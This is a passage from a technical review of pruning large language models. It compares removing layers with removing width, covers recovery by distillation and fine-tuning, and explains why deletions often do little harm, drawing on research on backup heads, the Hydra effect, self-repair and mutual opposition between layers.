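The depth-cut models then received continued pretraining, a much stronger treatment that updates every weight on a large collection of web text, code and books. This took up to two weeks on eight processors, and the model cut by 60% recovered to 55.0%. The main result, that depth removal outperforms rival methods under heavy cuts, depends on this step. No width-cut model in the comparison received it, so the eleven-point gap with LLM-Pruner could come entirely from the extra training.

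ShortGPT's attempt at recovery was less successful. Men and colleagues replaced nine layers of Llama-2-7B with small feed-forward networks and trained the resulting model on 50 billion tokens. Average multiple-choice accuracy rose from 43.9% after removal to 45.9%, about a third of the way back to the intact model's 50.2%.

### Rankings that change during retraining

Nvidia has done the largest experiments comparing the two approaches, and its researchers favored removing width. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut the 32-layer Nemotron-4 15B to roughly half its size in several ways. They then retrained each smaller model by distillation, which teaches it to match the probabilities that the intact model gives to every possible next token. Each retraining run was short, at 1.8 billion tokens. The first two columns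 of numbers show how far the smaller model's predictions were from the intact model's, and the last shows its loss per token on held-out text.

| Parts removed | Distance from intact model, before | After | Loss per token, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| Heads, feed-forward units | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Heads, feed-forward units, stream dimensions | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
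| All four | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that width removal beats depth removal, but only after retraining. Their table does show width removal ahead, but it was already ahead before any training, at 6.33 against 8.35 for depth removal. Retraining instead reversed the order of width removal alone and a mixture of width and depth removal. The mixture began ahead and fell behind after about 200 training steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Removing heads and units while leaving the residual stream intact also looked best at first but finished third.

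These reversals are a good reason to distrust a ranking made right after a large cut. Before training, all these models had distances of 5 to 8 and were close to useless, so their order meant little. When Muralidharan and colleagues compared 15 candidate shapes for an 8-billion-weight model, the ranking kept changing for about 300 steps and then settled.

The width-cut model did better even though it was smaller, which strengthens the case for cutting width. It kept 7.74 billion weights, while the depth-cut model kept 9.39 billion. The width-cut model's loss was 0.106 lower per token, so the depth-cut model's perplexity was about 11% higher.

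The search for the best shape is limited evidence for removing width rather than layers, because it only considered models with 29 to 32 layers and so couldn't have found a good shallow one. The 8-billion-weight model that Muralidharan and colleagues adopted keeps all 32 layers and all 48 heads, and saves weights by narrowing the residual stream and the feed-forward sublayers.

### Minitron from Llama 3.1 8B

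In a follow-up, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, made a cleaner pair. They cut Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion weights twice, once by depth and once by width:

| | Intact | Width-cut | Depth-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Stream dimensions | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward units per layer | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
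| Query heads per layer | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Multiplying out these dimensions gives about 4.51 billion weights for the width-cut model and 4.54 billion for the depth-cut one. The width-cut model still has 7% more weights inside its layers, because its narrower residual stream makes its embedding table smaller.

The width-cut model kept all 32 query heads in every layer, though each head's matrices shrank with the residual stream. Sreenivas and colleagues report that width removal gave better accuracy when they kept the heads and cut the other dimensions. Their result therefore supports narrowing the stream and shrinking the feed-forward sublayers, and it is a small piece of evidence against removing heads.

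For the depth cut, removing the 16 layers whose individual removal raised the loss least gave a WinoGrande score of 50%, which is chance. Removing the consecutive layers 16 to 31 instead gave 59.5%, and that version was kept. Both scores are from before retraining.

They then trained each model by distillation on 94 billion tokens, after adapting the intact model to the new training text with about 100 billion tokens. The scores below are in percent, except for XL-Sum, a summarisation test scored by overlap with a reference summary.

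| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-cut | Depth-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| WinoGrande | 77.3 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| ARC, hard questions | 57.9 | 55.6 | 52.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.0 | 42.9 | 38.2 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| XL-Sum | 30.0 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

The width-cut model scored higher than the depth-cut model on all eight benchmarks, mostly by small margins. The gap was large on GSM8K, where the width-cut model kept 85% of the original score and the depth-cut model kept 35%. A comparison using only MMLU would have shown a gap of under two points.

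The gap in maths narrowed after Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned both models on maths and code, then on instructions, and then on preferences between answers. The width-cut model then scored 79.8% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for the depth-cut model and 83.8% for Meta's instruction-tuned 8B model. The depth-cut model moved ahead on MMLU (61.2% to 59.9%), GPQA (a test of graduate-level science) and a test of calling software functions. The width-cut model led on the other five tests, including one of following instructions, where it scored 79.5% against 66.8%.

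Some of the depth-cut model's disadvantage may come from how it was retrained. In their earlier paper, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend matching only the final probabilities when a model keeps most of its layers, and matching its internal states as well when it loses many. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the final probabilities for both models, although the depth-cut model had lost half its layers. It might have recovered more if they had also matched its internal states, as the same group had recommended.

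Removing layers gave a clearly larger speed-up than removing width. The depth-cut model handled 2.7 times as many requests per second as Llama 3.1 8B, and the width-cut model 1.7 or 1.8 times as many (the paper gives both figures). Unlike in Kim and colleagues' tests, width removal did make the model faster. The width-cut model's new dimensions are multiples of 1,024, and the tests used an optimised program that processed 64 requests at once on the small models and 32 on the large one. This difference in batch size accounts for some of both speed-ups.

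A comparison at equal speed would give the depth-cut model more layers. If running time is proportional to the number of layers, the depth-cut model could keep 18 to 24 layers and still match the width-cut model's 1.8-fold speedup, depending on whether it could also process 64 requests at once. With 24 layers it would have 6.3 billion weights. Nvidia does not report running this comparison, which could well reverse the result on GSM8K, the test where removing layers hurt most.

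### How much the depth-cut model can recover

Shrestha and colleagues tested the public version of Nvidia's depth-cut model, which had not been fine-tuned on maths, instructions or preferences. They first trained it further on answers to the Dolci prompts, as they had done with their own shortened models. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, a harder version of the programming test, which they count as 49% and 34% retention. It still made mistakes on simple sums that need no written working, so 94 billion tokens of distillation had not restored basic arithmetic.

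They treat this only as suggestive evidence, since the model differs from theirs in how much Nvidia removed, which layers it chose and how it trained the result. Nvidia's figure of 71.1% after full fine-tuning is a further reason for caution, because it shows that the depth-cut model can do most of the school maths that the intact one can if it gets enough of the right training. Shrestha and colleagues' result is better evidence about what a modest amount of training can repair.

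After 94 billion tokens of retraining, a good score shows that the pruned model was a useful starting point and that its shape suits the task, but it no longer shows that the removed parts were redundant in the original. A model with 32 thin layers might learn better than one with 16 thick layers, whatever weights each inherited. Separating the effect of shape from the effect of inherited weights would require training both shapes from random weights on the same data and subtracting their scores from those of the pruned models. Muralidharan and colleagues included one model with random weights, which reached a loss of 3.95 after 1.8 billion tokens, when the pruned models were near 2.1. Inherited weights clearly help, at least early on. But that control had only one shape, with full depth, so it can't show whether removing depth or removing width leaves more useful weights.

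### A newer comparison without retraining

Layer removal has improved since ShortGPT, and comparisons have started to include the better methods. Ding and colleagues choose layers by their Shapley values and report lower perplexity and higher accuracy than both depth methods and the width methods LLM-Pruner, Wanda-sp and FLAP. They list SliceGPT as a depth method, although it removes no layers.

The paper's perplexity table covers Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, with cuts that match the removal of 3 to 12 layers. It includes SliceGPT, and the gap is very large.

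| Layers removed, or equivalent | SliceGPT | ShortGPT | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108.1 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 212.9 | 36.4 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 291.8 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 393.9 | 158.0 | 38.1 |

SliceGPT probably did this badly because it had too little calibration text. To make the comparison fair, Ding and colleagues calibrated every method on the same ten short book excerpts, which total at most 1,280 tokens. That is enough to rank 32 layers, but SliceGPT has to estimate which of 4,096 directions in the residual stream matter. Since 1,280 tokens can reveal at most 1,280 directions, it would have to choose among the rest more or less blindly. SliceGPT needed more data than the other methods, so these figures are poor evidence about redundancy in the residual stream.

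### Heads alone

None of these experiments compares removing layers with removing heads alone, because the width methods either remove feed-forward units along with heads or remove no heads. The head-removal studies described earlier allow a rough comparison, but their results are mixed. Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the heads from OPT-66B, which hold as many weights as about 15 of its 64 layers, and accuracy barely fell, though they ranked the heads separately for each task. Sok and colleagues removed an eighth of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which hold at most 168 million weights, less than one of its 218-million-weight layers, yet the model's score on factual questions fell by seven points.

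A direct comparison on Llama-2-7B would take little compute. An experimenter could delete three layers from one copy and 290 heads from another, which removes about 607 million weights from each. The experimenter should rank layers and heads on the same calibration text with the same kind of score, such as the measured rise in loss, and rescore them after each round of deletions. Each cut also needs a control that removes the same number of layers or heads at random, because otherwise a bad ranking would look like a lack of redundancy. The experimenter should test both copies on written maths solutions as well as multiple-choice questions, before and after the same amount of recovery training. Both cuts should spare the first and last layers, which are known weak points, so that damage there doesn't decide the result.

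### The comparisons side by side

The last column of this table shows which kind of removal did better on the stated test. The models compared have roughly the same number of weights unless the row gives different sizes.

| Study | Model | What they cut | Recovery training | Test | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and 13B | Layers, against heads and units or stream dimensions; about 25% | None | Multiple choice | Depth, clearly |
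| Men and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Same | None | Generation | Width, mainly through one yes/no test |
| Men and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Same | None | Generation | Depth, by one point |
| Men and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and 13B | Layers, against heads and units; about 20% | None | Multiple choice | Depth, by 1.3 and 0.2 points |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-13B | Layers, against heads and units; 20% to 37% | Same LoRA training for both | Multiple choice, perplexity | About level; depth faster |
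| Kim and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Same; 45% and 60% | Same LoRA training for both | Multiple choice | Width, by 3 to 4 points |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Nemotron-4 15B | 16 layers, against heads, units and stream dimensions; the width-cut model was smaller | Distillation, 1.8 billion tokens | Loss on held-out text | Width |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 layers, against units and stream dimensions | Distillation, 94 billion tokens | Eight tests, including maths and code | Width on all eight; depth faster |
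| Sreenivas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | Distillation, then fine-tuning | Eight tests of the finished assistant | Width on five, depth on three |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 3 to 12 layers, against stream dimensions | None | Perplexity | Depth, with too little calibration text for the width method |

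## Finding out why a deletion did little harm

Comparing cuts of equal size shows which kind of removal does less harm, but it doesn't explain why the harm is small. A layer or head can be deleted with little harm because it does little, because another part of the model does the same work, or because later parts compensate for its absence. The reason affects what else can be deleted. A part that does little can be removed along with many others. If two parts do the same work, one of them has to stay, and if a later part compensates for an earlier one, the later part has to stay.

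### A toy model with two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and a cap keeps that score from rising above 2. Removing either head leaves the score at 2, but removing both takes it to 0. An experimenter who tested one head at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needs neither.

Removing A gives the same result in two other toy models. In one, A adds nothing and B adds 2. In the other, A is in an earlier layer than B and adds 2, while B adds 2 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. The table shows the right answer's score in all three models.

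| Intervention | A does little | A and B do the same work | B makes up for the loss of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its intact output | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing head A may do little harm because A does little, because head B duplicates it, or because B compensates for its loss. Removing A alone gives the same score in all three cases. To test whether A does little, the experimenter removes B alone and then both heads. If A does little, removing both lowers the score no more than removing B alone. To tell duplication from compensation, the experimenter records B's output in the intact model, then inserts it while running the model without A. If the score now falls, B had been changing its output to compensate for A.

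Accuracy on a multiple-choice test has a similar cap, because a bigger lead for the right option doesn't raise the score. Softmax has a milder version of this effect. Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens and each head adds 2 to the right one's lead. With both heads the lead is 4 and the right token gets a probability of 98%. With one head it gets 88%, and with neither it gets 50%. Deleting one head raises the loss by 0.11 and deleting both raises it by 0.67, about three times the sum of the increases from the two single deletions. The first deletion doesn't change accuracy. Heads whose contributions simply add up can therefore look like each other's backups. Measuring the lead itself avoids the problem, because it falls by 2 with each deletion.

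### When a layer barely turns the stream

Men and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect that deep layers in pre-norm models do little. They start from an earlier result about transformers with random weights, before any training. After $L$ layers, the expected squared length of a token's stream $x_L$, which has $d$ dimensions, satisfies

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right)d \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\lVert x_L\rVert^2 \;\le\; \left(1 + \tfrac{3L}{2}\right)d$$

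The length of the stream therefore grows roughly with the square root of depth. The updates do not grow in the same way, because normalisation gives each sublayer an input of the same scale at every depth. If $u_l$ is the update that turns $x_{l-1}$ into $x_l$, the cosine between input and output is

$$\cos(x_{l-1}, x_l) = \frac{\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert}{\lVert x_l\rVert} + \frac{u_l \cdot x_{l-1}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert - \lVert u_l\rVert}{\lVert x_l\rVert}$$

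As depth increases, $\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert$ and $\lVert x_l\rVert$ grow together while $\lVert u_l\rVert$ stays bounded, so the cosine approaches 1 and Block Influence approaches 0. Men and colleagues infer that removing a deep layer may have little effect on the model.

A simple case shows a problem with that inference. Suppose the embedding and every update in a 32-layer model have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The stream then has length $\sqrt{l}$ when it enters layer $l$ and $\sqrt{l+1}$ when it leaves, which gives a Block Influence of 0.29 for layer 1, 0.047 for layer 10 and 0.015 for layer 32. Yet all 32 layers contribute equally to the final stream, and their scores differ only because the stream is longer when it reaches the later ones.

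Men and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only random initialisation. As evidence for trained models, they point to the high similarity between input and output in the deep layers of existing models and of pre-norm models they trained themselves. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* why training might preserve the pattern. A model could offset the growth of the stream by enlarging the weights of its later layers, but most training runs penalise large weights. Some changes to training do make late layers contribute more. The argument also fails for the last layer, which should be the easiest to remove but is one of the hardest.

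Even in a trained model, a small change in direction can decide the output. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream enters a late layer as (10, −0.5) and the layer adds (0, 1), so the stream leaves as (10, 0.5). The cosine similarity between input and output is 0.995, so Block Influence is 0.005. If the right token's score minus that of its only rival is six times the stream's second coordinate, the layer moves this difference from −3 to 3 and the right token's probability from 5% to 95%. Normalisation makes no difference here because the stream has the same length before and after the layer.

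Csordás and colleagues checked whether this happens in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems from GSM8K. Relative to the length of the stream, updates shrink sharply around the middle of the model, especially those from attention, and grow again only in the last few layers. But skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, so the smaller updates in this model still matter to the output.

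### Layers as gradual refinement

A common explanation for why models still work after losing layers is that each layer slightly improves a draft of the prediction, so no single layer is essential. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated Veit and colleagues' deletion experiment, apparently for the first time on a transformer, and reported that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

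Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also swapped neighbouring layers. Write $f$ and $g$ for the updates that two successive layers compute from a stream $x$. The three versions of the model then produce

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:}\quad & x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \\
\text{swapped:}\quad & x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) \\
\text{first layer deleted:}\quad & x + g(x)
\end{aligned}$$

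Swapping two adjacent layers doesn't change the model's output if neither layer's update depends on the other's. Swapping therefore tests whether their order matters, while deletion also removes one layer's contribution.

Lad and colleagues ran the deletion and swapping tests on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. The middle layers therefore depend only loosely on their order, but the greater harm from deleting one is evidence that each contributes to the prediction.

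GPT-2 tolerated the changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons, which their experiments cannot separate. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and probably encourages redundancy. Its layers are also smaller, so each deletion removes fewer weights.

From these results and others, they proposed four stages of processing:

| Stage | Where | Proposed role | Evidence |
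|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combining neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Building up information about the context | Other studies can read more facts from the stream here, but it is no closer to predicting the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turning that information into likely next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way through |
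| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removing features that would blur the prediction | Neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and because they describe averages over many tokens, any particular kind of token may follow a different pattern.

For deletion, the important question is whether late layers build on one another or adjust the prediction separately. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer and measuring how much the update of each later layer changed:

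$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. In another experiment, a layer was skipped only for the tokens up to some position. Skipping layers in the second half this way hardly affected the tokens after that position, except for some layers at the very top.

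Late layers thus seem to work mainly on the token being predicted and to pass little on to later tokens. This would explain why Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its GSM8K score in the ShortGPT-gen experiment, where only the prompt tokens skipped nine late layers. It would also explain why removing the same layers for every token did much more harm, since the model then lost their adjustments to each token it wrote.

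Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar division on multiple-choice questions. The models identified the suitable options in the first half of their layers and settled on an answer in the second half. A shortened model that keeps the first half may therefore still pick out the plausible letters, which could be one reason MMLU scores fall little when late layers are removed. In multi-token answers, the first token needed more layers than the rest, so a test that scores only later tokens could miss some damage.

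### Whether models use depth for longer chains of reasoning

If each step of a problem needs the result of the step before, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in two sets of questions, MQuAKE, which requires chaining together a known number of facts, and MATH, which grades its problems by difficulty. For each layer $l$ they measured an effect $e_l$ on later tokens, as in the skipping experiment, and computed a depth score:

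$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

A model that relied equally on layers 10 and 20 would score 15, and one that relied mostly on layer 20 would score close to 20. The score did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty of the problem.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a shallower model. Each layer of the larger model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers rather than adding new steps at the end.

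*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the comparison within the Qwen 2.5 family. Larger models used more layers for this kind of building up, but the share of layers used this way stayed stable. That share did not increase significantly in versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, or on harder tasks.

These are failures to find an effect, and the depth scores come from only 20 examples per level of difficulty. The architecture does allow deeper processing. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used later layers. A linear map between two models can also match most of the residual stream while missing a small part that matters to the answer.

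Song and colleagues found that some deep layers are vital for written maths, which seems at first to contradict this picture. In Qwen3-8B, the sharpest drops on GSM8K came from removing layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer). Removing some of layer 35's heads individually cut accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect on it.

A head in the last layer has no later layers to supply with intermediate results, so it can only influence the token being predicted, directly or through the feed-forward sublayer that follows it. Its importance is therefore compatible with the view that late layers refine predictions, and the 60-point drop may come partly from badly formatted or unfinished answers. The result differs from the one for Llama-2-7B, which predicted ordinary text almost as well without any attention in its last layer, but the two experiments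 used different tests as well as different models.

Song and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a retrieval task, finding the value for a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but removing any later layer made almost no difference. They scored the task by comparing the probabilities of given answers, the same method that had concealed the damage from removing deep layers on MMLU. The older LLaMA-7B also lost accuracy on this task when they removed layer 8 or layer 10, and removing single heads in layer 8 lowered it by up to five points. A layer can therefore be important for one model or task even if it does little for another.

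### When two parts do the same work

An experimenter can detect duplicated work by removing two parts together and checking whether the damage exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Llama-2-7B has only 496 pairs of layers, so testing all of them is practical. Testing every pair of heads is much harder because its 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and pairwise tests may miss work duplicated across larger groups.

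Lad and colleagues found signs of overlap among neurons that predict word endings. They took 32 of the most active neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens in GPT-2 XL, and trained simple classifiers to tell from their activations whether the next token was "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used just one. This suggests that many neurons contribute to the same prediction. But each may add information the others lack, so the result doesn't show that any of them could be deleted without harming the prediction.

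The best-documented backup group consists of heads in GPT-2-small that help with the name-completion task on which Li and Janson compared ablation methods. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model's raw score for the right name is 2.57 higher than its score for the other name, and removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads take over. Removing the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Because the lead is measured in raw scores, the flattening effect of softmax can't explain the excess.

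The method looks for backups by asking which heads become more important once the main group has gone. If $E(u)$ measures how much removing head $u$ changes the intact model's predictions, and $E(u \mid S)$ how much removing it changes those of a model already without the group $S$, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S) - E(u)$$

A head scores zero if it never matters or if it matters equally in both models, while a dormant backup scores high. With the three main heads as $S$, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs. This score identified the eight backups at 0.941, compared with 0.603 on the same scale for zeroing heads one at a time in the intact model. The result depended on the choice of $S$, averaging 0.40 when the experimenters instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

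They then removed the three main heads while holding the heads that the method had found at the outputs they had in the intact model. The lead fell sharply. In terms of the toy models, the heads that the method found are compensating, because they add more to the right name after the main three are removed, rather than duplicating them all along. Removing both groups would not have been enough to distinguish compensation from duplication.

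### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Measuring compensation requires knowing what a part contributed before its removal. Its direct effect is what it adds to the right token's score straight through the residual stream. For a part with output $o_c$ at the final position,

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = \frac{(o_c \odot \gamma)\, w_t}{S}$$

where $w_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the right token $t$, $\gamma$ is the final normalisation's learned gains and $S$ is the size of the whole stream, by which the final RMSNorm divides. The direct effects of the embedding and every sublayer add up to the token's score. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that score when the experimenter lets every later part recompute its output.

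Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_c$$

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The direct effect has changed by −0.5 and the score by −0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

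This definition works best for parts near the end of the model. An early layer mostly supplies information to later layers, so it has almost no direct effect but a large total effect. The formula then gives a negative number, which indicates that the ablation disrupted later layers.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they applied resample ablation to a single sublayer and recorded how the direct effect of every later sublayer changed.

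"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which ablating attention in one layer made the attention sublayer in layer 20 contribute more to the top token's score. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The contributions of other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many late feed-forward sublayers had been lowering the top token's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less, which also reduced the overall drop in that score.

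Across all the prompts, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated attention sublayer was in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The responses tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where they accounted for 92% of the variance. Changes in later attention compensated more when the ablation was in the early layers, but by layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward sublayers. On average, repair was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

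The model was trained without dropout, which rules out the explanation earlier researchers offered for backup heads. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network, which would favor networks that still work when parts fail.

### Self-repair after removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, rather than whole attention sublayers, on ordinary text in several families of models. For many heads in the later layers, ablation led to self-repair. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that a head's average is a poor guide to any one prediction. Sometimes the score of the right token rose above its original value. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the loss after ablation.

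Part of the repair came from normalisation, which has nothing to do with later heads or neurons changing what they do. Removing a head usually makes the final stream shorter, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_c$$

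If a token has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and deleting the head shrinks the stream enough to make $S/S'$ equal 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31. The 2% rescaling has therefore offset 38% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The type of ablation affects how much it compensates. On the 2% of tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most, the residual stream shrank in all cases after zero ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 91% after resample ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation divisors at their original values during the test.

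Individual neurons accounted for another part of the compensation. In LLaMA-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often counteracted the head in the intact model and did so less after it was deleted. The neurons that compensated also differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

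Rushing and Nanda suggest that gradual refinement would produce self-repair as a side effect. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest one normally does it and leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. In GPT-2-small, the backup heads also copy the name when they are given the residual stream that reaches the main name-copying heads. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired, so the account cannot cover every kind of head.

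### Compensation or released opposition

Much of the evidence for self-repair has a simpler explanation than the word "repair" suggests, because the model need not detect a loss or respond to it. Suppose an early part adds 1 to the right token's score, and a later part always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the early part added. The net contribution is 0.3. Deleting the early part removes both the 1 and the −0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though the early part's net contribution was only 0.3.

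Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They tested how four models of 7 to 9 billion weights judged whether short statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half the margin between "True" and "False".

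Instead of deleting those neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activations in steps, from the value on the original statement to the value on its partner. They write $\lambda$ for the setting, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the partner's value. At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. A component that switched on only when the main neurons failed would give a flat line followed by a jump. Instead, most gave an almost straight line:

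$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For instance, a component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 4 at the partner's value. It already opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and moving their activations only removes that opposition. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the two intermediate ones well.

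The same scale shows how drastic an ordinary deletion can be. A neuron's activation $v$ corresponds to a setting of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are its activations on the statement and its partner, and $m$ is their average. If the neuron has an activation of 5 on one and 4 on the other, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -9$, far outside the range from −1 to 1 that the statements themselves produce. The straight lines hold only inside that range, and beyond it the responses level off. A component's reaction to zero ablation may therefore say little about its normal role.

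Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Much of the gap is probably due to the different interventions. Swapping a neuron's activation for a similar one doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, but removing a head's contribution usually does.

Their evidence covers one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the 81 components for having output weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. A wider sample could contain more components that switch on only when something is missing. On the name-completion task in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the main heads.

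Whole layers show a related pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's update partly opposed the previous one's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two updates are equal in length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, and in the OLMo models it appeared only during pretraining.

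Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's update and found that the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove much of the next layer's correction, so the stream changes by less than the deleted update. Because these corrections also occur in the intact model, they are not evidence of a mechanism for coping with damage. They also complicate the idea of steady refinement, since each layer partly undoes what the previous layer added.

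### Repair shrinks in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how compensation changes with model size. They again used the name-completion task, and zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They split the outcome exactly into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the loss that remains at the output. $R$ is the gain from heads that had been suppressing the correct name and now suppress it less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward sublayers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2-XL, removing the ten strongest heads triggered 0.97 of repair, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32, $B$ for 0.51 and $N$ for about 0.14.

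Removing ten heads does different amounts of direct damage in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Opposition from suppressing heads in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

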